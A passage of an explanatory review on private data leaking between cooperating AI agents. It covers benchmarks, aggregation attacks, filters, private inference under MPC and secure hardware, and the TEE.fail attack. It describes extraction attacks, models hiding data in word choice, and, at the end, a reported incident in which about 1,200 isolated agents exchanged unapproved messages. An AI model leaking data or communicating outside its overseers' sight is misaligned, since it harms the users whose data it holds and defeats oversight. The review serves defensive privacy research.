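| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% | 59.6% | 78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% | 41.3% | 61% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% | 48.7% | 51% |
| GPT-4o mini | 41.2% | 75.3% | 34.2% | 45% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked least on both channels, but an output check would have missed a larger share of its leaks than of any other model's. Checking the messages would have caught nearly every leaking trace for all five models. Every trace with a memory leak also had a leak in a message or the final output, so also checking the memory would have caught almost no additional leaking traces.

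Half of the scenarios included an attack, but attacks made little difference to how often messages leaked information. Messages leaked in 69.3% of traces without an attack and 66.3% of traces with the strongest kind. A smaller test without attacks found leaks in only 28% to 35% of messages. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the higher rate in the main experiment to its attacks, but that rate was 69.3% even in traces without an attack, so the difference remains unexplained.

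### Less careful with machines

Models may be less careful when they think no person will read what they write. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *The Interlocutor Effect*, gave four of the same models private records and a privacy policy, and changed only the description of the recipient and the format of the answer. In plain text, the models leaked in 83.3% of cases when the recipient was a person and 94.8% when it was an AI agent. (The rates are high because the requests were designed to extract private data.)

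When the models had to answer in JSON, a structured format that programs use to exchange data, the average leakage rates were almost equal, at 82.6% and 83.1%. But with JSON, describing the recipient as an AI agent raised leakage by about 10 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and lowered it by about 10 for Llama 3.3, so a structured format is not a dependable defence.

The effect may also have less to do with AI than the title suggests. In a follow-up, GPT-4o disclosed an average of 4.2 private fields to an ordinary user, 4.8 to a human engineer and 5.0 to an AI agent. The difference between the engineer and the agent could easily be due to chance. A similar test on Llama 3.3 found no significant effect.

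### Has data leaked if it stays inside the system?

A sceptic could argue that nothing leaked, because both agents belong to the clinic and may run on the same server, and no outsider has read Ben's record.

El Yagoubi and colleagues partly accept this objection in *AgentLeak*, where they distinguish exposure, leakage and harm. *Exposure* means that an agent processes private data internally, which it often has to do. *Leakage* means that the data crosses a trust boundary without authorisation, for example into a log or an outside tool. *Harm* means that someone without authorisation reads or exploits it. They claim that excessive sharing makes a breach more likely, not that every case of it is a breach.

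An attacker who takes over the insurance worker can steal Ben's diagnoses only if the coordinator has sent them. Messages may also end up in logs that more employees can read, and memory may keep the data long after the appointment. El Yagoubi and colleagues add that privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR and the US health privacy law HIPAA also limit internal sharing, but they leave open how these laws apply to messages between agents.

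In a smaller test with 100 scenarios per model, agents also sent private data to external tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios. The objection doesn't apply to these cases, because the data left the system. The objection is convincing when two agents have the same access rights, use no outside tools and keep no records. But AgentLeak counts excessive sharing between two such agents the same as sharing with an agent that should never have had access to the data.

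The benchmark is also inconsistent about what agents may share internally:

- The table of definitions treats all vault data as unauthorised in messages and memory.
- The text allows some fields on some channels, so a scheduling agent may receive the patient's name.
- The formula for leakage uses one list of necessary fields for every channel.

Under the first rule, the coordinator leaks information when it tells a worker whose appointment to book. If the detector applied that rule, the 68.8% includes some messages the agents needed to do their work. If leakage requires crossing a trust boundary, according to the text, many messages inside one system would count only as exposure. None of the three rules depends on which agent receives a field, so even under the third, a field that only the scheduler needs could also go to the insurance worker without counting as a leak.

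### Newer models and larger teams

AgentLeak tested five models, all from 2024. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) reran 485 AgentLeak scenarios on Llama 3.3 and three newer models (Qwen3-32B, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.7 Flash). They tracked one forbidden field in each scenario, so they did not have to judge what the workers needed to know. They then added agents to the team that were not permitted to see this field and measured how often it reached one of them.

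The larger teams had four to ten agents. In some, a coordinator directed all the workers. Others had a hierarchy with two levels below the top agent, or let every agent talk to every other. The forbidden field reached an added agent in 57% to 66% of runs with GPT-5-mini, 35% to 50% with Qwen3-32B, 21% to 24% with Llama 3.3 and 9% to 12% with Gemini 3.7 Flash. Newer models don't reliably leak less, since GPT-5-mini leaked more than twice as often as Llama 3.3. These rates aren't comparable with AgentLeak's 68.8%, which counts any private field in any message. The three newer models are fairly small, so the results may not apply to the most capable models.

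Gemini's average leakage rate was low, but it varied widely by kind of data. In the hierarchy, Gemini passed on identifiers such as social security and account numbers at most 3.7% of the time, but internal notes in 36% of cases and criminal histories in 64%.

The software that connects the agents mattered even more than the model. Ogundoyin and Ikram ran Qwen3-32B in eight *frameworks*, which are toolkits for building such systems. Leakage ranged from 0.29% with Google ADK to 43.38% with AutoGen. Four frameworks were above 20% and the other four below 1%. El Yagoubi and colleagues' earlier conclusion that the problem was systemic now looks too sweeping. They had based it on similar rates in all four frameworks they tested. But a low rate doesn't always mean good protection. LlamaIndex leaked only 0.5%, and when its agents passed on a value that could be checked, the value was correct only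 36% of the time.

Shared memory may explain part of the difference in leakage between frameworks. In AutoGen's hierarchy, the forbidden field reached an added agent in 34.0% of runs when at least one such agent was in direct contact with the agent that first had the field, but in only 2.8% when the field had to pass through another agent first. In LangGraph, the rates were 55.9% with direct contact and 60.3% without it. AutoGen's agents have to repeat a value in every message to pass it along, while LangGraph keeps a shared state that later agents can read. Ogundoyin and Ikram consider this a likely explanation but haven't ruled out others.

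Deliberate attacks on agents' memory also succeeded less often when the attacker was farther from its target. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Topology Matters*, planted private data in one agent and had another try to extract it over ten rounds. The attacker succeeded more often when the agents had more connections.

### How harmless answers add up to a secret

Data minimization can fail when applied to each message separately, because several harmless answers may together reveal a secret. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, give the example of Alice, an agent that wants to find out who flew to Honolulu at the company's expense. Her travel notes list flights by employee number, and three other agents each hold a different table.

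| Step | Source | What Alice learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Her own travel notes | A certain employee number was on flight 702 to Honolulu |
| 2 | Gorosti's payment records | That employee used a company voucher |
| 3 | Slyvie's staff records | The number belongs to Jane Smith in Marketing |
| 4 | Kerstin's approval records | Manager B approved the trip |

The employee number appears in every table, so Alice can join them and learn that Jane Smith flew to Honolulu on a company voucher, even though a list of staff numbers and names seems harmless on its own, as does a list of payment methods without names. Unlike agents 2 and 4 in the ring protocol, who pooled their views on purpose, the other three agents here are honest and each answer one question.

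Patil and colleagues tested several defences on 119 scenarios. Each scenario had a harmful version and a harmless one, in which the combined answers revealed nothing sensitive. They gave the attacker, which ran on Qwen3-32B, a correct plan for combining the answers, so the results don't depend on whether it could produce one itself.

In the simplest defence, each agent reasons step by step before it answers but knows only its own data. In the other three defences in the table, agents also know which combinations of data are dangerous and what the questioner has asked before. In the first of these, an agent uses this information to infer what the questioner is after. In the second, it judges the same question several times and refuses if any verdict is negative. In the third, the agents share their records of the conversation and vote. The first number in each cell is the percentage of secrets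 that stayed safe, and the second is the percentage of harmless tasks that still succeeded.

| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 31 / 69 | 34 / 66 | 71 / 64 |
| Inferring the questioner's aim | 89 / 57 | 97 / 53 | 94 / 62 |
| Several verdicts from one agent | 97 / 57 | 93 / 61 | 81 / 66 |
| Consulting other agents | 87 / 70 | 90 / 70 | 88 / 66 |

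With step-by-step reasoning, Qwen's two numbers add up to 100, as do Gemini's. Refusing the same share of questions at random would work equally well, so for these models the defence didn't separate harmful requests from harmless ones. GPT-5 did much better, even with this simple method.

Patil and colleagues conclude that consulting others gives the best balance, measured by the average of the two percentages, but this is true only for Gemini. With Qwen, taking several verdicts from one agent scored slightly higher (78.7 against 78.4), and with GPT-5, two other methods did. The better argument for consultation is that all three models completed at least as many harmless tasks with it as with step-by-step reasoning, while Qwen and Gemini lost 5 to 13 points with the other two defences in the table.

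In the Honolulu example, agents that inferred Alice's aim refused all three of her questions. Agents that consulted one another told her about the payment but withheld the name and the approval. The voting rule isn't entirely clear, because Patil and colleagues say that a single vote against answering blocks a reply, but they describe the Honolulu decision as a majority vote, which would allow more answers.

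Consultation has another drawback, which the results don't measure. To notice a dangerous combination, the agents share their earlier questions and answers, so each may see information that only Alice had asked for. Kerstin's agent could learn how Jane Smith paid for her flight, which it doesn't need to know, so consulting to prevent a violation of data minimization could itself cause one.

Such combinations may be rare in systems not designed to produce them. Ogundoyin and Ikram examined 172,949 pairs of agents in which neither agent had the forbidden field, and found none that could reconstruct it by combining their views. Patil and colleagues, by contrast, built every scenario so that the pieces would fit together. The risk is probably greatest where many tables use the same employee or customer number, as they often do in company databases.

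### What the defences prevent and what they cost

El Yagoubi and colleagues tested prompts, separate roles and filters as defences in systems without attackers. Most worked well on the final output but hardly at all on messages and memory.

| Defence | Final outputs that leaked | Messages and memory that leaked |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 48% | 31% |
| Prompt to protect privacy | 19% | 29% |
| Separate roles | 22% | 28% |
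| Filter on the final output | 1% | 31% |
| LlamaGuard | 6% | 30% |
| PromptGuard | 8% | 29% |

The filters failed because they did not check the internal messages. The prompt's failure is more surprising, because the agents had received its instruction to protect privacy. Such an instruction seems to affect mainly what agents tell the user.

The baseline rates are also odd. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the high rate for final outputs to their choice of tasks, which required more disclosure than usual. Such tasks should have raised the internal rate too, but it was less than half the rate in the main experiment. The table is therefore more useful for comparing defences than for predicting how much a real system would leak.

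Filtering the internal channels worked much better. In a separate test of 120 scenarios, a program removed unnecessary vault fields from messages and memory, and internal leakage fell from 31.5% to 2.4%. Task completion also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some workers no longer received data they needed. In 50 other scenarios, the agents could not share any sensitive data, and task success dropped to between 35% and 65%.

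An access rule can reduce this drawback by taking the recipient into account. Ogundoyin and Ikram built a filter called RECONS, which looks for private data in a message, checks whether the recipient may have it, and changes it only if not. In the clinic, RECONS would let Ben's policy number reach the insurance worker unchanged, but would remove his diagnosis or replace it with something vaguer. It can also encrypt a number without changing its format, so other programs can still process it.

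| Filter | Forbidden data that still got through | Permitted data that still arrived |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 96.7% | 0.0% |
| Presidio, a standard tool for finding personal data | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| Redaction of everything detected | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| RECONS | 29.3% | 94.1% |

RECONS blocked about as much as full redaction and let far more permitted data through. But the evidence for the second result is weak, because only 303 of the 34,884 pieces of data in the test were permitted, and they came from ten of the 405 scenarios. The 0.0% in the first row also contradicts the paper's own definition, since all permitted data should arrive if nothing filters it. And the test measured whether data arrived, not whether the agents completed their tasks, so it doesn't show whether RECONS would have avoided the losses that El Yagoubi and colleagues found.

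RECONS failed to detect the private data in 95.5% of the remaining leaks, so better access rules wouldn't have prevented them. It let through 18% of names, addresses and similar values but 56% of facts such as diagnoses and legal strategies, which can appear in any wording. AgentLeak's filter may have reached 2.4% because it worked from the vault's list of private fields. An organisation could give a filter a similar list for each task, but someone would have to write and update it.

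*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey, recommends controls at every step, not just at the output. The earliest control limits the data an agent receives. AirGapAgent, described in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, uses a separate program to select the data a task needs and gives the agent nothing else. If the insurance worker never receives Ben's diagnoses, it can't put them in a message, a log or a tool call, however anyone phrases the question. But the program selects the data before the work begins, and if it leaves out a field that turns out to be necessary, the agent has to ask for more or fail.

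## Sealing the agents so that only the result comes out

Users could run their assistants in a sealed environment and control what comes out, rather than trust the assistants to disclose the right amount. The assistants of Ana, Ben and Carla could then share whole calendars, including clinic visits, as long as nobody outside could observe the exchange and only the meeting time came out. The three users would again have agreed on a function, which runs these assistants with these instructions on these calendars and outputs one of the week's 40 working hours or "none". The simulation definition then applies to AI assistants as it does to sums and auctions, but someone has to build the sealed environment.

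### Running a language model under MPC

MPC can compute any function, so in principle it can run a language model on inputs that nobody else sees. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems that do this with MPC, computation on encrypted data, or both. The largest model that anyone had run under conventional protection had 13 billion parameters, while some commercial models have more than a trillion. For a model with 70 billion, the paper projects minutes to hours of computing per token, plus terabytes of communication for setup.

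*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites a measured speed of about five minutes per token for LLaMA-7B, a much smaller model. At that rate, a 100-token reply takes more than eight hours.

Most of a language model's arithmetic is multiplying numbers by fixed weights and adding the results. Servers that hold shares of the numbers can do this quickly, much as the Danish servers added up bids. But between these sums the model applies other functions, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. A single share doesn't reveal whether a number is negative, so the servers have to run a joint comparison for each of a vast number of values. These other functions take up most of the running time under MPC, whereas on an ordinary computer the multiplications do.

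*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) handles many of these steps with the same two building blocks, which makes it 1.24 to 1.5 times as fast as the best earlier system of its kind. It assumes two servers that follow the protocol and don't collude. Even a 1.5-fold speedup would only cut five minutes per token to a little over three. All these speeds are rough guides, since Das and colleagues found that only one of 1,891 possible pairs of systems was directly comparable.

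### A model as the trusted party

Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, propose returning to a trusted outsider, with a language model in that role. The parties agree on a model, a prompt, and the permitted inputs and outputs. For the two millionaires, the inputs would be two whole numbers, and the only permitted outputs would be "first" and "second". This is more useful for questions that nobody could write as a circuit, such as whether two research groups are working on the same problem.

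The proposal assumes that the model keeps nothing from one run to the next, that information flows only along agreed paths in a way the parties can verify, and that the model is trustworthy and good enough at the task. In the ideal version, the model is a chip in a Faraday cage, isolated like the poker players, and loses its memory when switched off.

| | MPC | Shared model |
|---|---|---|
| What keeps the inputs secret | A problem that is too hard to compute, or a limit on the size of the coalition | An environment that nobody can look into and that lets out only permitted outputs |
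| What happens to them afterwards | Nobody but the owner ever had them in readable form | The environment has to erase them |
| How the parties know the right program ran | Proofs attached to the messages, in protocols for malicious agents | A certificate for the model, prompt and limits |
| Why the answer is correct | A proof, for an exactly defined function | The model's ability |
| What a dishonest party can enter | A false input | A false input, or text that manipulates the model |
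| What the cost depends on | The size of the circuit | One ordinary run of the model |

Shumailov and colleagues call their guarantees heuristic and weaker than cryptographic ones. They doubt that full proofs are possible, because a request in ordinary language may not define an exact function.

Another test gave Gemini 1.5 Flash a job that cryptographers have long solved, checking whether a colouring of a network used three colours without giving two neighbours the same one. It was right 35% of the time. It accepted only 14% of the correct colourings, and 83% of those it accepted were correct. These figures imply that about 73% of the colourings were correct, so a program that accepted every colouring would have been right about twice as often. The prompt may have contributed to the errors, since it numbered the colours from 1 to 3 but gave an example that used 0 to 2. The model also dates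 from 2024. It was better at writing code to check a colouring, which suggests letting the model write the program and using a conventional method to run it.

Today's closest equivalent to the cage is a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a part of a processor that encrypts a program's memory and keeps out even the computer's owner. It can also sign an *attestation*, a statement of exactly which program is running. Duddu and He cite benchmarks in which the slowdown is below 7%.

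### How many bits an answer can carry

The number of possible outputs limits how much a run can reveal, just as the number of permitted moves does in a game. The three assistants have 41 possible answers, so each run reveals at most log₂ 41 ≈ 5.4 bits on average about all the calendars together. A calendar that shows only whether each of 40 hours is free can contain 40 bits, so no answer could pass on even one whole calendar, however badly the assistants behaved.

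A free-text answer has no such limit. If a model chooses each token from 100,000 possible tokens, a 20-token sentence can carry up to 332 bits, enough for all three calendars. A manipulated model could hide the calendars in its choice of words, where a filter that looks for appointments would miss them.

The output format must permit only the possible answers to the question. In one example from Shumailov and colleagues, two companies each target some of five age ranges and want to know how many they have in common. There are six possible counts, which carry at most 2.6 bits. But the suggested output is any decimal number, which in the usual 32-bit form could carry both companies' complete lists, at five bits each. Silence can also be an output. In another example, a model watches a business tenant's camera recordings and alerts the landlord only if it sees serious damage. A day without an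 alert means the model saw no serious damage, so the system reveals up to one bit a day.

The limit restricts how much information gets out, but not which information. If a dishonest participant can manipulate the model, a single yes-or-no answer could reveal whether Ben has an appointment at the clinic. The bits also add up over repeated runs, as they did when Ana compared numbers with Ben.

Some tasks need free text. Duddu and He built what they describe as the first working version of the shared model, and let it answer open questions about a private document in which a program had marked names, places, dates and similar details as secret. Attackers knew these secrets and optimised their questions to extract them. Without defences, three models revealed secrets word for word in 57% to 100% of their answers.

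Duddu and He then trained the models to resist such questions and had a second model, Qwen3-8B, check every answer and rewrite it if necessary. Afterwards, 1% to 3% of answers revealed a secret, counting paraphrases. That is a large improvement, but still far above the negligible probability cryptographers require. If each question had an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker who asked 100 questions would get at least one secret about 87% of the time.

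Duddu and He acknowledge that the true rate may also be higher, because a secret that the program failed to mark doesn't count as a leak. They used Qwen3-8B both to filter the answers and to judge whether paraphrases leaked, so both checks could miss a disclosure that the model can't recognise. They pad the answering model's output to a fixed length to hide its running time. But a rewrite takes about 29 seconds, so unless the system delays every reply equally, a slow reply indicates that the first draft probably contained a secret.

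### An inventor and a buyer

An inventor can hardly sell an idea without describing it, but a buyer who has heard the description no longer needs to pay. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, suggest that two AI agents settle the matter inside secure hardware:

1. The inventor and the buyer both agree to use the hardware. If either refuses, the inventor keeps the idea secret.
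2. The inventor gives one agent the idea, and the buyer gives the other a budget.
3. Inside the hardware, the inventor's agent explains the idea, and the two agents bargain over a price.
4. If both accept, the hardware releases the idea to the buyer and the payment to the inventor.
5. If either agent walks away, the hardware deletes the whole session.

Suppose the idea is worth $1 million with the buyer's investment and $400,000 if the inventor has to develop it alone. Working together creates an extra $600,000, which the agents split equally. The buyer pays the inventor $700,000, so each gains $300,000. Without the hardware, the inventor keeps the idea secret, which leaves it worth $400,000, and the buyer gains nothing.

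The inventor could instead use zero-knowledge proofs to show that the idea has certain properties, but the buyer would have to know which properties to ask about. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who receives proof that a machine lifts 10,000 pounds on very little fuel, then pays for it and discovers that the machine is an elephant. Agents that can inspect the whole idea avoid this problem.

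AI agents make mistakes, so the design limits the damage. The budget caps how much the buyer's agent can overpay, and the inventor's agent rejects offers that are too low. In one example, the most valuable possible idea is worth 1 and the inventor should get 60% of an idea's value. The buyer stops gaining on average once payment errors reach 0.4 without a budget cap, or 0.6 with one. However, the main model sets the budget equal to the idea's value, which the buyer doesn't yet know.

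If the deal fails, the buyer should learn only that the agents didn't agree. But by then the buyer's agent has heard the whole idea, and it can choose when to walk away. The timing can carry a message, as it can when card players quit a protocol early. To prevent this, the hardware would have to report every failure at the same fixed time.

### A device on the memory slot

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack on the secure hardware in current servers. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attacker must place a small device between a memory chip and its motherboard slot and take control of the core of the operating system. The attack takes three minutes. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the equipment costs less than $1,000.

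The device records encrypted data on its way to and from memory. *TEE.fail* (2025) explains that when the data have few possible values, the attacker can build a dictionary that matches encrypted values to the originals. Playing cards encrypted without randomness have the same weakness.

The researchers extracted cryptographic keys from Intel's and AMD's secure environments on fully updated machines, in some cases including the keys that sign attestations. An attacker with a signing key can forge the certificate. The researchers also ran programs outside the protected environment of an Nvidia graphics processor while still passing its attestation check. The inventor's software would then confirm that the hardware was sealed while the hardware's owner read everything.

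Neither processor maker promised a fix. Intel repeated that such physical attacks are outside the scope of its protection, and AMD gave the same reason for planning no countermeasures in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Excluding these attacks may be reasonable if a cloud company with locked data centres runs the machine and has no interest in the secrets, but if the buyer runs it, the inventor has almost no protection.

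Stephenson and colleagues expected hardware to fail sometimes, so they suggest splitting the idea among machines from several providers, a certain number of whom would have to collude to read it. They also calculate how valuable an idea can be before collusion becomes profitable. If three providers are needed, each breach has a 50% chance of being noticed, and a provider that gets caught pays $1 million, that limit is $21 million. But outsiders have little to notice when a provider attaches a device to its own server. With a 1% chance of detection, the limit falls to about $92,000.

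Duddu and He's September 2026 prototype runs on one of the Intel technologies that TEE.fail broke, and they leave side-channel attacks on the hardware out of scope. A shared model on a single machine cannot stay secure if an attacker takes over that machine completely, whereas an MPC protocol can withstand the complete takeover of one server because that server holds only shares.

### Checking the seal

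The inventor gains nothing from a secure environment if the inventor's agent doesn't trust it enough to discuss the invention. In *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026), ten language models each played the inventor's agent and replied to a buyer's enquiry. Another model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the invention it disclosed. The study simulated the secure hardware and its attestation.

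| What the agent learned about its environment | Average disclosure |
|---|---:|
| It is not secure | 0.303 |
| It is secure, according to the prompt | 0.445 |
| The same, and the attestation check passed | 0.468 |
| The same, but the attestation check failed | 0.091 |

A failed check made all ten models more guarded. But an unsupported claim of security, which anyone can type, raised average disclosure, and a passed check then raised it further by only a sixth as much. After a passed check, Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure score rose from 0.237 to 0.640, while GPT-4o disclosed much less. The scores cover only a single reply, and an agent might reasonably withhold some information at the start of a negotiation.

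It would be safer for the user's own software, rather than the agent, to check the attestation and release the secret only if it is valid. This would not protect against a forged attestation.

Someone also has to test whether agents are isolated while they run. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files (summarised in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*). Greenblatt, who took part in the investigation, confirms in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents were placed in separate environments and that nobody had approved their communication.
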